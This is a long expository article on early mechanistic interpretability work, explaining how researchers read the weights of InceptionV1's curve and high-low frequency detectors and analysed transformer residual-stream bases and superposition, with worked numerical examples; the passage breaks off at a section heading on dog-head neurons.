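# Reading neural network weights directly: early work on vision models and transformers, 2020 to 2022

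## What it means to read a network's weights

The weights of a neural network are the stored numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts them over many examples until the network does its task well, and after that they stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight, but reading several million decimals does not reveal how the network tells a dog from a car. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain this by reverse engineering the network, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

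Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups studied neural networks by inspecting their weights directly. A team at OpenAI traced small pieces of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers at Anthropic analyzed the weight matrices of very small language models. Others divided networks into clusters by the strength of their connections, or factored the weight matrices of larger language models into simpler parts. One motive was safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that developers keep discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training them.

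Before 2020, hardly anyone had studied neural network weights directly, and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls this neglect surprising. Researchers had published pictures of the first layer of vision models, worked out toy networks by hand and reported summary statistics. But as far as the OpenAI team knew, nobody before them had matched the weights between a network's inner layers to meaningful algorithms.

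### How a layer computes

A network consists of layers, and in the simplest case a layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. It passes the total through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. Without nonlinearities, any stack of layers would reduce to one large multiplication. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

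Take a neuron that receives the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its weights are −1, 2 and −1, and its bias is −0.5. On the strip 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, a bright pixel between two dark ones, the total is

(−1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.2) − 0.5 = 1.0,

and ReLU leaves it at 1.0. On an evenly bright strip of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 the total is −0.5, so the activation is 0. On 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, a dark pixel between two bright ones, the total falls to −2.1, and the activation is again 0.

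A layer's weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron, its biases form a vector b, and the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) from its input x. The activations depend on x, but W and b are the same for every input.

### Weights and activations as evidence

The activations 1.0, 0 and 0 show how the neuron responds to three strips. The weights and bias determine its response to every possible strip: it fires exactly when twice the middle pixel exceeds the sum of its neighbours by more than 0.5. Recorded activations could make that rule a good guess, but they could not establish it. They also don't show how strongly a strip suppresses the neuron. The even strip and the dark-centred strip both gave 0, although the dark-centred strip produced a much lower value before the ReLU. The negative weights preserve this difference, but the ReLU discards it, which *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally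 Tense Images* (2024) raises as a concern for anyone who studies a neuron through the images that suppress it most.

The volume of the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which matters little for three pixels but a great deal for a photograph. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah treats this "curse of dimensionality" as the obstacle that every method of interpretation has to get around. Some researchers study toy networks with few inputs, and others study behaviour close to a single example. A third approach, in which Olah was once quite invested, is to consider only realistic images, in the hope that they fill a small part of the space. That part is still enormous, because an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side.

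A programmer who reverse engineers a piece of software faces an input space just as large, but can manage because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters (its weights and biases) are also a finite description, "if we can somehow understand them". That is a demanding condition, since the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters. Olah replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people do often come to understand such systems eventually. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because human engineers built the operating system out of parts that other engineers were meant to follow. But Olah does expect understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

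One unit's contribution to another's input equals the weight between them times the first unit's activation. If the first unit almost never fires on real photographs, even a large weight may have almost no effect. If the second unit's total input stays below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the contribution has no effect. The weight fixes the size of the contribution per unit of activation for every input, but researchers have to record activations to learn how often the contribution occurs and whether it changes the second unit's output.

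A network's weights give more information than a map of the connections in a biological brain. As Voss and colleagues observe, such a map shows only which weights are not zero. It doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

### Naming the two ends of a weight

The three-pixel neuron was easy to read because its inputs were pixels. A neuron deep in a network might instead have a weight of 1.7 from unit 212 in the layer below and −0.9 from unit 87. It fires more when unit 212 fires and less when unit 87 does, but a reader can't relate this to the image without knowing what those two units respond to and what the later neuron represents. Supplying those meanings is called contextualizing the weight, and the need for it was the central difficulty of all this work.

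The first layer of a vision model is easier to read than later layers because its inputs are pixels. Each neuron there computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch of the image, as Guerzhoy (2017) explains to students in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. In a colour model, each neuron has one grid of weights for red, one for green and one for blue. Together they make a small colour image, often a striped patch that picks out edges at one angle. Olah describes first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically" in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk.

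Deeper layers can also be pictured, but the pictures show less. A neuron there may have weights from hundreds of channels instead of the first layer's three colour channels. Voss and colleagues recommend non-negative matrix factorization as a quick way to reduce those hundreds to three components, which can be displayed as red, green and blue. The resulting image shows whether the weights have an orderly spatial arrangement, so it is a decent check that the neuron has learned something. It doesn't show what the neuron has learned, because the three colours no longer stand for anything in particular.

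In Olah's comparison with compiled software, the parameters correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron (or a combination of neurons) to a variable. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Compilation removes the names, so the reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory belong together and what each holds. In the talk, Olah showed a list with entries such as "is_curve = ???" and "is_wheel = ???", and said the task, "not at all easy", was to understand all the neurons correctly and then understand the weights between them. At the time, the team understood roughly 3,000 of the about 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers. Reading a weight requires understanding the units at both ends, so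 in the later layers the readable share of the weights was presumably smaller than the share of understood neurons.

The team relied heavily on feature visualization to name neurons. A program alters an image step by step so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly, and the finished image serves as the neuron's label. Voss and colleagues describe these images as automatic variable names, but producing them requires running the network. Reading the weights in a vision model's hidden layers was therefore less direct than the phrase suggests, because researchers used activations to find out what the units were and weights to find out how the network built one unit from others. Some networks can be read without this reliance on activations. In a transformer that has only attention layers, the mathematics is linear enough to express the whole computation in terms of its inputs and outputs, which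 are both words.

Voss and colleagues discuss two further obstacles. The first is that one unit can affect another several layers away, with no single weight connecting them. Researchers usually multiply the intervening weight matrices together and ignore the nonlinearities, which yields "expanded weights". These often show a simpler pattern, but they can also mislead. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to the boundaries of objects, where fine texture meets blur, whichever side the texture is on. It takes input from some units that fine texture excites on the left and inhibits on the right, and from others with the opposite arrangement. The two cancel in the expanded weights, so an earlier texture unit that strongly affects the boundary neuron appears to have no connection with it. The second obstacle is the number of weights. The team mostly looked at the largest ones and did not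 know how much the many small weights they left unread mattered.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture a layer's output as a cube. Two of its axes give the position in the image, the third gives the channel (which detector is running), and each cell holds one activation. Researchers use the word "neuron" differently, as the Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes. Some mean a single cell of the cube, while others, including the InceptionV1 team, mean a whole channel.

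A small grid of weights, rather than a single weight, connects each pair of channels. A five-by-five grid gives the earlier channel's effect at each of 25 positions around the later neuron's location. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read these grids by sign. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. A layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. With 200 input channels and 100 output channels, five-by-five grids contain 500,000 weights in total. The grid layout still helps the reader, because a curve or a bar of positive values stands out in a grid and would be hard to spot in a list of 25 numbers.

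Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next one. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The model then applies a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer reads from the stream by matrix multiplication and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

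Each attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel, which move information from one position to another. One pair of weight matrices determines which tokens a head draws on, and another pair determines what information it moves. MLP layers apply neurons to each position separately. These neurons work much like the one in the worked example, though usually with a smoother activation function than ReLU. In a standard transformer, each MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the toy models they studied in 2021, in part because they had had much less success with these layers.

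### Features, directions and bases

A layer's activations on one input are a list of numbers, which define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. A basis is a set of directions that combine to produce every point in exactly one way. The most obvious basis for a layer is its individual neurons.

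A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with a single neuron or with a direction across many. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. "Feature" has proved hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has found but people have not. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledge that it is slightly circular.

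Whether it makes sense to examine single neurons depends on the architecture. Nothing in a transformer's design singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose one layer writes to the stream through a matrix W_O and a later layer reads through W_I, so that the product W_I W_O gives the connection between them. Now rotate the stream by some matrix R, and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads:

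(W_I R⁻¹)(R W_O) = W_I W_O.

Every coordinate of the stream has changed, but the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 to be more meaningful than any other direction. Researchers describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

Rotating the neurons' totals and then rotating them back can change what a layer computes if a ReLU is applied in between. For example, ReLU turns totals of 1 and −1 into activations of 1 and 0. If the totals are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. Because a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the neuron directions are special, which encourages features to line up with them during training. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions work on bytes, which encourages programmers to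 keep each piece of information within a byte. Convolutional layers and MLP layers have a privileged basis in this sense, though their features often fail to line up with neurons.

Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. The outliers remained even after they altered the normalization step, the only operation in the model that depended on the choice of coordinates, yet rotating the trained model hardly changed its accuracy. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm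 that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A later experiment, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation. A 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam showed no privileged basis in its residual stream. So the training procedure breaks the symmetry between coordinates, although the symmetry still holds for what the transformer computes.

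Even where neurons are the natural units, many are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that this makes weights harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 connections. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

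*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, two terms that are easy to confuse. A layer in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons store two features along diagonal directions, both neurons respond to both features, and someone reading the weights only has to find the right rotation to recover units that each respond to one feature. No rotation can do this for a layer in superposition, because the layer has more features than dimensions and a basis has only one direction per dimension.

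## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: an algorithm read from the weights and rewritten by hand

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read, and the OpenAI team did its most thorough work on neurons that did not seem polysemantic. Ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each fires most for curves at its own orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. The team studied what makes these neurons fire, traced the weights that lead to them from the pixels, and wrote a network by hand that detects curves much as they do.

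Curves were a useful test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons correspond to anything people can name. Most accepted that neurons in the first layer detect edges, while many doubted reports of neurons for ears or cars. A curve is only a little more complex than an edge, but InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into categories, which didn't directly encourage it to detect curves. Curves are also easy to draw on a computer, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for the team to follow the connections back to the pixels. InceptionV1 doesn't seem to be a special case, since Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in other image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

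### Displaying many weights at once

The team's basic picture was a grid of the weights connecting two neurons, with the neurons' feature visualizations beside it. Since a single neuron may have hundreds of these grids, *Visualizing Weights* describes several ways to view many at once. The simplest is to print them side by side. For two related families of neurons, the grids can form a table, with the earlier family across the top and the later one down the side, so that a reader can look for a pattern that repeats across cells.

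Another method collects the weights from all the earlier neurons at one position in the grid. These weights define a direction in the earlier layer's space, and feature visualization can be applied to any direction, not only to single neurons. For a car neuron, doing this at each position produced a small mosaic with windows at the top and wheels below. The method fails where one position has strong weights from unrelated neurons, because a single image then has to represent all of them.

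Factoring the weights reduces many grids to a few. The team did this for six high-low frequency detectors, neurons that fire when there is fine texture on one side of their patch of the image and blur on the other. Suppose each of the six reads from 200 channels through five-by-five grids, which makes 30,000 weights. Arrange them as a matrix W with 150 rows (six neurons times 25 positions) and 200 columns, and look for two smaller matrices such that

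W ≈ AB,

where A is 150 by 2 and B is 2 by 200. Each row of B is a weighted group of channels, and each column of A holds six grids, one per neuron. The 30,000 weights have become 700 numbers. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of A and B to be zero or positive. The team used a "one-sided" version, which drops this requirement for one of the two matrices because a network's weights can be negative.

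For the high-low frequency detectors, one factor was a group of channels that respond to fine texture, and the other was a group that respond to blur. The six neurons differ mainly in the spatial arrangement of the two. But factors are less convenient than neurons in some ways. A factor can mix unrelated things, as a polysemantic neuron does. The ReLU acts on neurons, not factors, so the factors no longer show where the nonlinearity takes effect. And if each neuron has its own factors, the results are hard to combine into one picture of the network.

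The last tool, the expanded weight, describes the connection between neurons several layers apart. To compute it, the researchers replace each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and take the derivative of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b takes its strongest input from five neurons that compare black and white with colour, which isn't easy to interpret. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs check for the absence of colour at the centre.

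The grids for the curve detectors are expanded weights. InceptionV1 saves computation by squeezing a layer into a small number of channels, called a bottleneck, before applying the three-by-three or five-by-five grids. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic because a few of them have to carry so much information, so the team multiplied the two sets of weights together and read the product. This ignores the ReLU on the bottleneck. If a bottleneck channel has a total of −2 and a weight of 0.5 to the next neuron, the ReLU turns the −2 into zero and the channel contributes nothing, but the multiplied weights would count a contribution of −1. To see the actual effect on a given image, a researcher can compute the derivative for that image with the ReLU left in place, but the result holds only for similar images.

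### What the curve neurons respond to

The weights between two curve detectors are hard to interpret unless both neurons really detect curves. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors in mixed3b do. Four concern behaviour: the images that feature visualization produces, the photographs that make the neurons fire, their responses to drawn curves, and how their responses change as an image rotates. The other three use the weights and concern how the network builds the neurons, what later layers use them for, and whether a person can rebuild them. Several of the behavioural tests come from neuroscience, where researchers use them on cells in the visual cortex.

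Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team added an optimization term that rewarded variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the curves cause the firing rather than merely correlating with it. However, an image that drives a neuron to its maximum may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. A neuron that fires strongly for curves could also fire weakly for something else, and the optimized image would show only the curve.

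The team therefore examined how one of the ten, neuron 379 (written 3b:379), responds to ordinary photographs. Its total before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11 percent of cases. When it fires strongly, the image has a curve like the one in its feature visualization. When it fires weakly, the curve tends to be too flat or slightly off the right orientation. Totals near zero mostly come from straight lines or images without any arc. The most negative totals come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

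Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks. To check whether it detects clocks, the team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to 3b:379's total on a given photograph. They then ran feature visualization on these contributions to picture what had driven the neuron. The pictures showed curves and no other parts of a clock.

Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He sampled the images evenly from activation bands 100 units wide, so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The categories corresponded well to different levels of activation, but the neuron also fired for many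 images in which he had seen no curve.

The team argues that a good number of these images do contain curves, but that they are too subtle for a person to notice after hours of sorting. Cammarata had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The contribution pictures showed curves in many of the disputed images, and the team concluded that in these cases 3b:379 detects curves better than people do. This may be right, but it is the weakest step in the argument, because the pictures are made of the features that feed the neuron. Many of those features are themselves line and curve detectors, so the pictures would tend to show curves even where the neuron had misfired.

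There was also a problem with how to count. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images Cammarata would call curves fall among the weak responses or the cases of no response at all. Judged by frequency alone, the neuron would look like a poor curve detector. But a rare strong response may matter more to later layers than a frequent weak one. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size, which gives its share of the neuron's expected value:

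E = Σ p(x) · x,

where p(x) is the probability of activation x. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 on nine images in every hundred and at 900 on one image. Both levels contribute 9 to the expected value, although the first is nine times as common.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the output of 3b:379. The team considers the measure conservative and attributes much of the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the neuron. The result fits the claim that the neuron is a curve detector, but 55 percent is still a modest majority, and the label may leave a good deal of weak activity unexplained.

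Photographs aren't labelled with the radius or orientation of the curves in them, so the team drew curves with known values of both. Some of these drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. The strongest responses came from drawings with nearly the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Tight curves excited each neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, as one would expect, since a full circle contains a curve at every orientation and a straight line contains none.

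The team then replaced the curves with angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape that points the right way. The neurons responded more weakly to angles than to curves, and mainly when one arm of the angle lay along the direction of the preferred curve. The responses grew as the researchers rounded off the corner in steps. Straight edges within a narrow band of orientations also excited the neurons a little, which makes sense if one thinks of an edge as a curve with a very large radius.

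These drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature a person would hardly notice could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so a curve detector's response is not a precise measure even of curves. The team saw the same fragility in other families of neurons, as early as the second layer.

Finally, the team rotated photographs that excite one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's response faded, the neighbouring one began to fire, which confirms that the ten are rotated versions of the same detector. The ten leave some gaps in the circle of orientations, and the two largest are at the top. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps, and researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to the network years later found additional curve detectors there.

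In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues accept that none of this rules out a second cause of firing, and claim only that any such cause would have to be rare or weak. Test images alone could not exclude it, but the weights leading to the neuron might reveal it.

### From edges to curves

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how the network builds the curve detectors over its first five layers. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters build proto-lines, proto-lines build lines and early curves, and these build the full curve detectors.

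Gabor filters are the striped edge detectors common in the first layer. Several Gabor filters at the same angle, lined up end to end, combine into a proto-line detector, which roughly detects a longer line. The line detectors built from proto-lines respond more specifically to lines. The network builds curves in much the same way, except that the short pieces turn gradually from one end to the other. At each step, the strong positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the later neuron detects, which is the straight line that just touches the shape at a point and runs in the same direction there. For instance, a line detector in the third layer excites an early curve detector in the fourth wherever the line would lie along the curve.

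The curve detectors improve from layer to layer. Those in the third layer mostly fire for several nested curves at the same orientation, which probably helps later detectors respond to a wide range of radii. In the fourth layer, mixed3a, a single curve is enough to make them fire. The detectors in both layers also fire weakly for a curve facing the opposite way, which the team calls an echo, but those in mixed3b do not.

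The five-by-five grid between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full curve detector at the same orientation has a simple structure. Olah and colleagues describe an arc of strong positive weights with small negative or zero weights around it. With invented numbers, such a grid for a shallow arch might look like this:

```
 0.0   -0.1   -0.1   -0.1    0.0
-0.1    0.4    0.6    0.4   -0.1
 0.5    0.3    0.0    0.3    0.5
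 0.1   -0.1   -0.1   -0.1    0.1
 0.0    0.0    0.0    0.0    0.0
```

Suppose the image contains an arch in the right place, and the early detector fires with activation 1 at five positions along it: the two ends of the third row and the three middle cells of the second. The contribution to the full detector is

0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.4.

If the same five activations lay in a straight line along the second row, the contribution would be only 1.2, and along the top row it would be −0.3. So the full detector's response depends on whether the pieces of curve form a larger curve in the right place, not just on how many there are.

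When the two detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two agree better. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. This probably explains what happened to the echoes. Suppose an image contains a curve facing the wrong way for a full detector. The early detector that matches the full detector's orientation has an echo, so it fires weakly, say at 0.2. The early detector for the opposite orientation fires at 1. With weights of 1 and −0.6, the total is

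(1 × 0.2) + (−0.6 × 1) = −0.4,

and the ReLU turns it into zero. The same inhibition would also explain why, among photographs, curves with the wrong orientation produced the most negative totals. Here the weights and the behaviour support each other, although the researchers had measured them separately.

Colour enters the circuit through the line detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows how line detectors take input from neurons that detect a contrast between two colours. A roughly horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, whatever the two colours, and negative weights from neurons that detect a change along it. A line between red and green areas therefore excites the detector as a line between blue and yellow areas would. This helps explain why curve detectors respond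 more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, and why it hardly matters which colours they are.

The curve detectors fire somewhat more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This effect, called combing, is only partly explained. The team suggested that curved things in photographs may often have such lines, as wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, or that the network may also use these neurons to detect fur. They also suggested that combing may be a by-product of how the network builds edge and line detectors. Edge detectors in the second layer have negative weights from perpendicular lines in the first, and a small amount of excitation from perpendicular lines further on may be a simple way to limit inhibition. The team did not clearly favour any of these explanations.

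Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions. The pattern of weights that combines small curve detectors into a small circle detector in one layer appears again where large curve detectors form a large circle detector. In the layer after mixed3b, the word "curve" becomes less useful. Photographs show that one neuron there fires for the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, although it looks at first like an upward-facing curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. Whether to call it a shape detector or an object detector is a matter of judgement, and any reading of its weights will depend on the choice.

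### Ten copies of one circuit

The full circuit contains far too many weights for anyone to keep in mind, and the team could describe it briefly only because so much of it repeats. When a family of neurons consists of transformed copies of one detector, such as the ten rotated curve detectors, the team calls it equivariant. The term comes from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

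f(g · x) = g · f(x).

Here x is an image and f(x) is a list of ten numbers, the activations of the ten curve detectors at one position. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image around that position by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn. On the right, g moves every entry in the list along by one place. The equation means that rotating the image has the same effect as relabelling the neurons. It holds only approximately for InceptionV1, because the family has gaps.

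The weights show the same symmetry. If T rotates both an earlier neuron a and a later neuron b by the same amount, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

except that the grid of weights rotates as well. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four full curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. There are sixteen grids between them, which look confusing at first. But each grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors. The four grids that lead to one full detector are therefore enough to predict the other twelve, and the most important of the four are the excitation from the same orientation and the inhibition from the opposite one. The researchers did choose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is presumably less tidy.

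Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program. Once a reverse engineer notices that the copies are the same, one explanation covers all of them. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this reduces the work of explaining the curve circuit about fiftyfold. The ten rotated copies in mixed3b would account for only about a tenfold reduction, so the estimate must also include repetition elsewhere in the circuit, among the line and edge detectors. A fiftyfold reduction would leave about 1,000 of the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters to explain.

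Rotation is common in the early layers, but other symmetries occur too. Some families consist of the same detector in different hues or sizes, and many detectors in the middle layers come in mirror-image pairs. Convolutional networks also have one symmetry built in, since they apply each detector at every position. Without it, the team would have had to study tens of thousands of copies of each neuron, which is closer to how a biological brain works.

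Studying one neuron in place of its whole family saves work but has two drawbacks. The stored weights don't mark which neurons belong to a family, so the researchers had to find the families by going through the neurons. One member may also have slightly different connections or a small exception, which a researcher would miss by reading another member and assuming they were all the same.

Olah and colleagues tested whether the pattern was real by training a new model, loosely based on InceptionV1, on the same photographs and forcing half its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they again found curve detectors, along with several other families they knew from the original. The constraint guaranteed rotated copies of some feature, but not that the feature would be a curve. The researchers count this as a successful prediction, though they did not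 try to tune the model and its accuracy on test images was very poor.

### The hand-written network

Someone who expects to find a curve algorithm may notice the weights that fit it and overlook the ones that don't. The team's strongest safeguard against this was to write the algorithm out as a working network. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, which build up to curve detectors as in InceptionV1. In his 2020 talk, Olah called this a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for a program written from a description of another program without copying its code.

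According to the Alignment Newsletter, the hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters, and its author set them without looking at the original's weights. The ideas came from the team's long study of the original network, but the author had to turn them into specific numbers, and a vague or mistaken idea would probably have produced neurons that don't detect curves.

*Curve Circuits* compares the two networks on drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. The researchers recorded how strongly each hand-written neuron and its original counterpart fired, and found that the hand-written neurons approximate the originals across the whole range. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues state the result a little more cautiously, writing that the hand-written weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. The original network also handles colours and textures well, but the hand-written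 one does much worse on them.

The hand-written version is good evidence that the team had understood the main algorithm. It shows that a sequence of line, early curve and full curve detectors, with positive weights along the tangent and inhibition from the opposite orientation, is enough to produce responses like those of the real neurons. It doesn't by itself show that InceptionV1 works this way, because two networks with different weights can respond similarly, especially on drawings that vary in only a few respects. The case that it does also depends on the team having first read the algorithm off InceptionV1's largest weights.

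The trouble with colour and texture matters because photographs are full of both, and a detector that works on plain drawings but is misled by fur or foliage lacks much of what makes the original useful. The team described finding curves across a wide variety of natural images as arguably still an unsolved problem in classical computer vision. The research behind *Curve Circuits* included a study of how shape neurons take in more information about texture and colour with each layer, so the team knew that the real circuit does this. The hand-written network reproduces the geometry of curve detection but leaves out most of the rest. A later list of open problems in interpretability included how well anyone could write curve detectors by hand and whether those detectors could include colour.

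The small weights are another gap. *Zoom In* reports no sign of a second cause of firing in the circuit, but it also reports many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. Each of these hardly matters alone, but together they could matter, depending on how they combine. For example, if 200 earlier neurons all fire at 1, and each has a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 to a curve detector with random sign, the contributions mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.3 in size. But if some kind of image makes only the neurons with positive weights fire, and there are 100 of them, the sum is 2, more than most single large weights could contribute. A reader who looks only at the largest weights can't tell these cases apart.

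The hand-written network leaves out the unexplained weights but still matches the original on drawn curves, which suggests that ordinary responses to plain curves don't need them. The weights might still help the original ignore distracting colours and textures, or produce some rare response that the tests did not reveal. They might also be leftovers from training that do nothing. *Visualizing Weights* mentions some hope that networks trained to have few connections would avoid the problem, but at that point people could only speculate about whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

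The team had also expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it, for ten neurons out of about 10,000. They argued that this overstates the effort needed to understand a network, because they had grasped the basics of the curve detectors at first glance and most of the later work went into testing and refinement. Shah was impressed that anyone could understand 50,000 parameters well enough to rewrite them from scratch, but he pointed out that large language models had billions. The fiftyfold saving depends on repetition such as equivariance, and he also wondered what equivariance would look like in language, or whether it occurs only in vision.

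Curve detectors were well suited to this kind of study. They lie a few layers from the pixels and form a regular family, anyone can draw test images for them, and each of the ten appears to respond to one kind of thing. Deeper in InceptionV1, the team found equally orderly circuits, but also many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

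## Dog heads and cars in InceptionV1: where reading neuron by neuron broke down

Researchers might have expected to find curve detectors, so the OpenAI team's method might have worked only for features that people already had in mind. The team also tried it on a family of neurons that nobody had predicted, and on neurons for dogs and cars several layers deeper. The method worked on all of these, but it stopped working in the layer after the car neuron, where neurons that mainly detect dogs also carried the car feature.

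### High-low frequency detectors

In mixed3a, the layer before the one with the ten curve detectors, the team found fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture beside blur. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) presents them as evidence that the method can handle at least somewhat unintuitive features. Many of the photographs that activate them most show a sharply focused object, such as the latticework of a microphone, against a blurred background. But the neurons also fire for the text of a watermark and for brushed metal beside a shiny screen, so they don't just detect the edges of objects. On drawn patterns, each neuron responded most to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

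The network could have built an oriented detector like this in at least two ways. It could have combined earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in one direction, or placed neurons with no preferred direction side by side. The weights show that it did the second. Most of the inputs to neuron 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. These two groups of inputs, the fine-texture and blur groups from the factorization described earlier, also feed all the other detectors in the family. Both factors responded to artificial textures mostly regardless of angle, so the orientation comes from how the network arranges them. One earlier neuron already detects a contrast between textures and might have supplied an orientation of its own, but its weights suggest that it serves as just another detector of fine texture.

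In the next layer, these neurons mainly help to detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from the family, eight detect boundaries of some kind, largely regardless of which side has the fine texture. Negative weights are also useful, because they can inhibit a neuron when a boundary crosses the middle of an object. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes boundary detectors as the apparent "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, since training only creates features that later layers can use.

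The team found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each network. Factoring the weights also gave one fine factor and one coarse one in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck. This was a useful check because a bottleneck resembles a factorization and could have made the two groups look cleaner.

### Dog heads facing left and right

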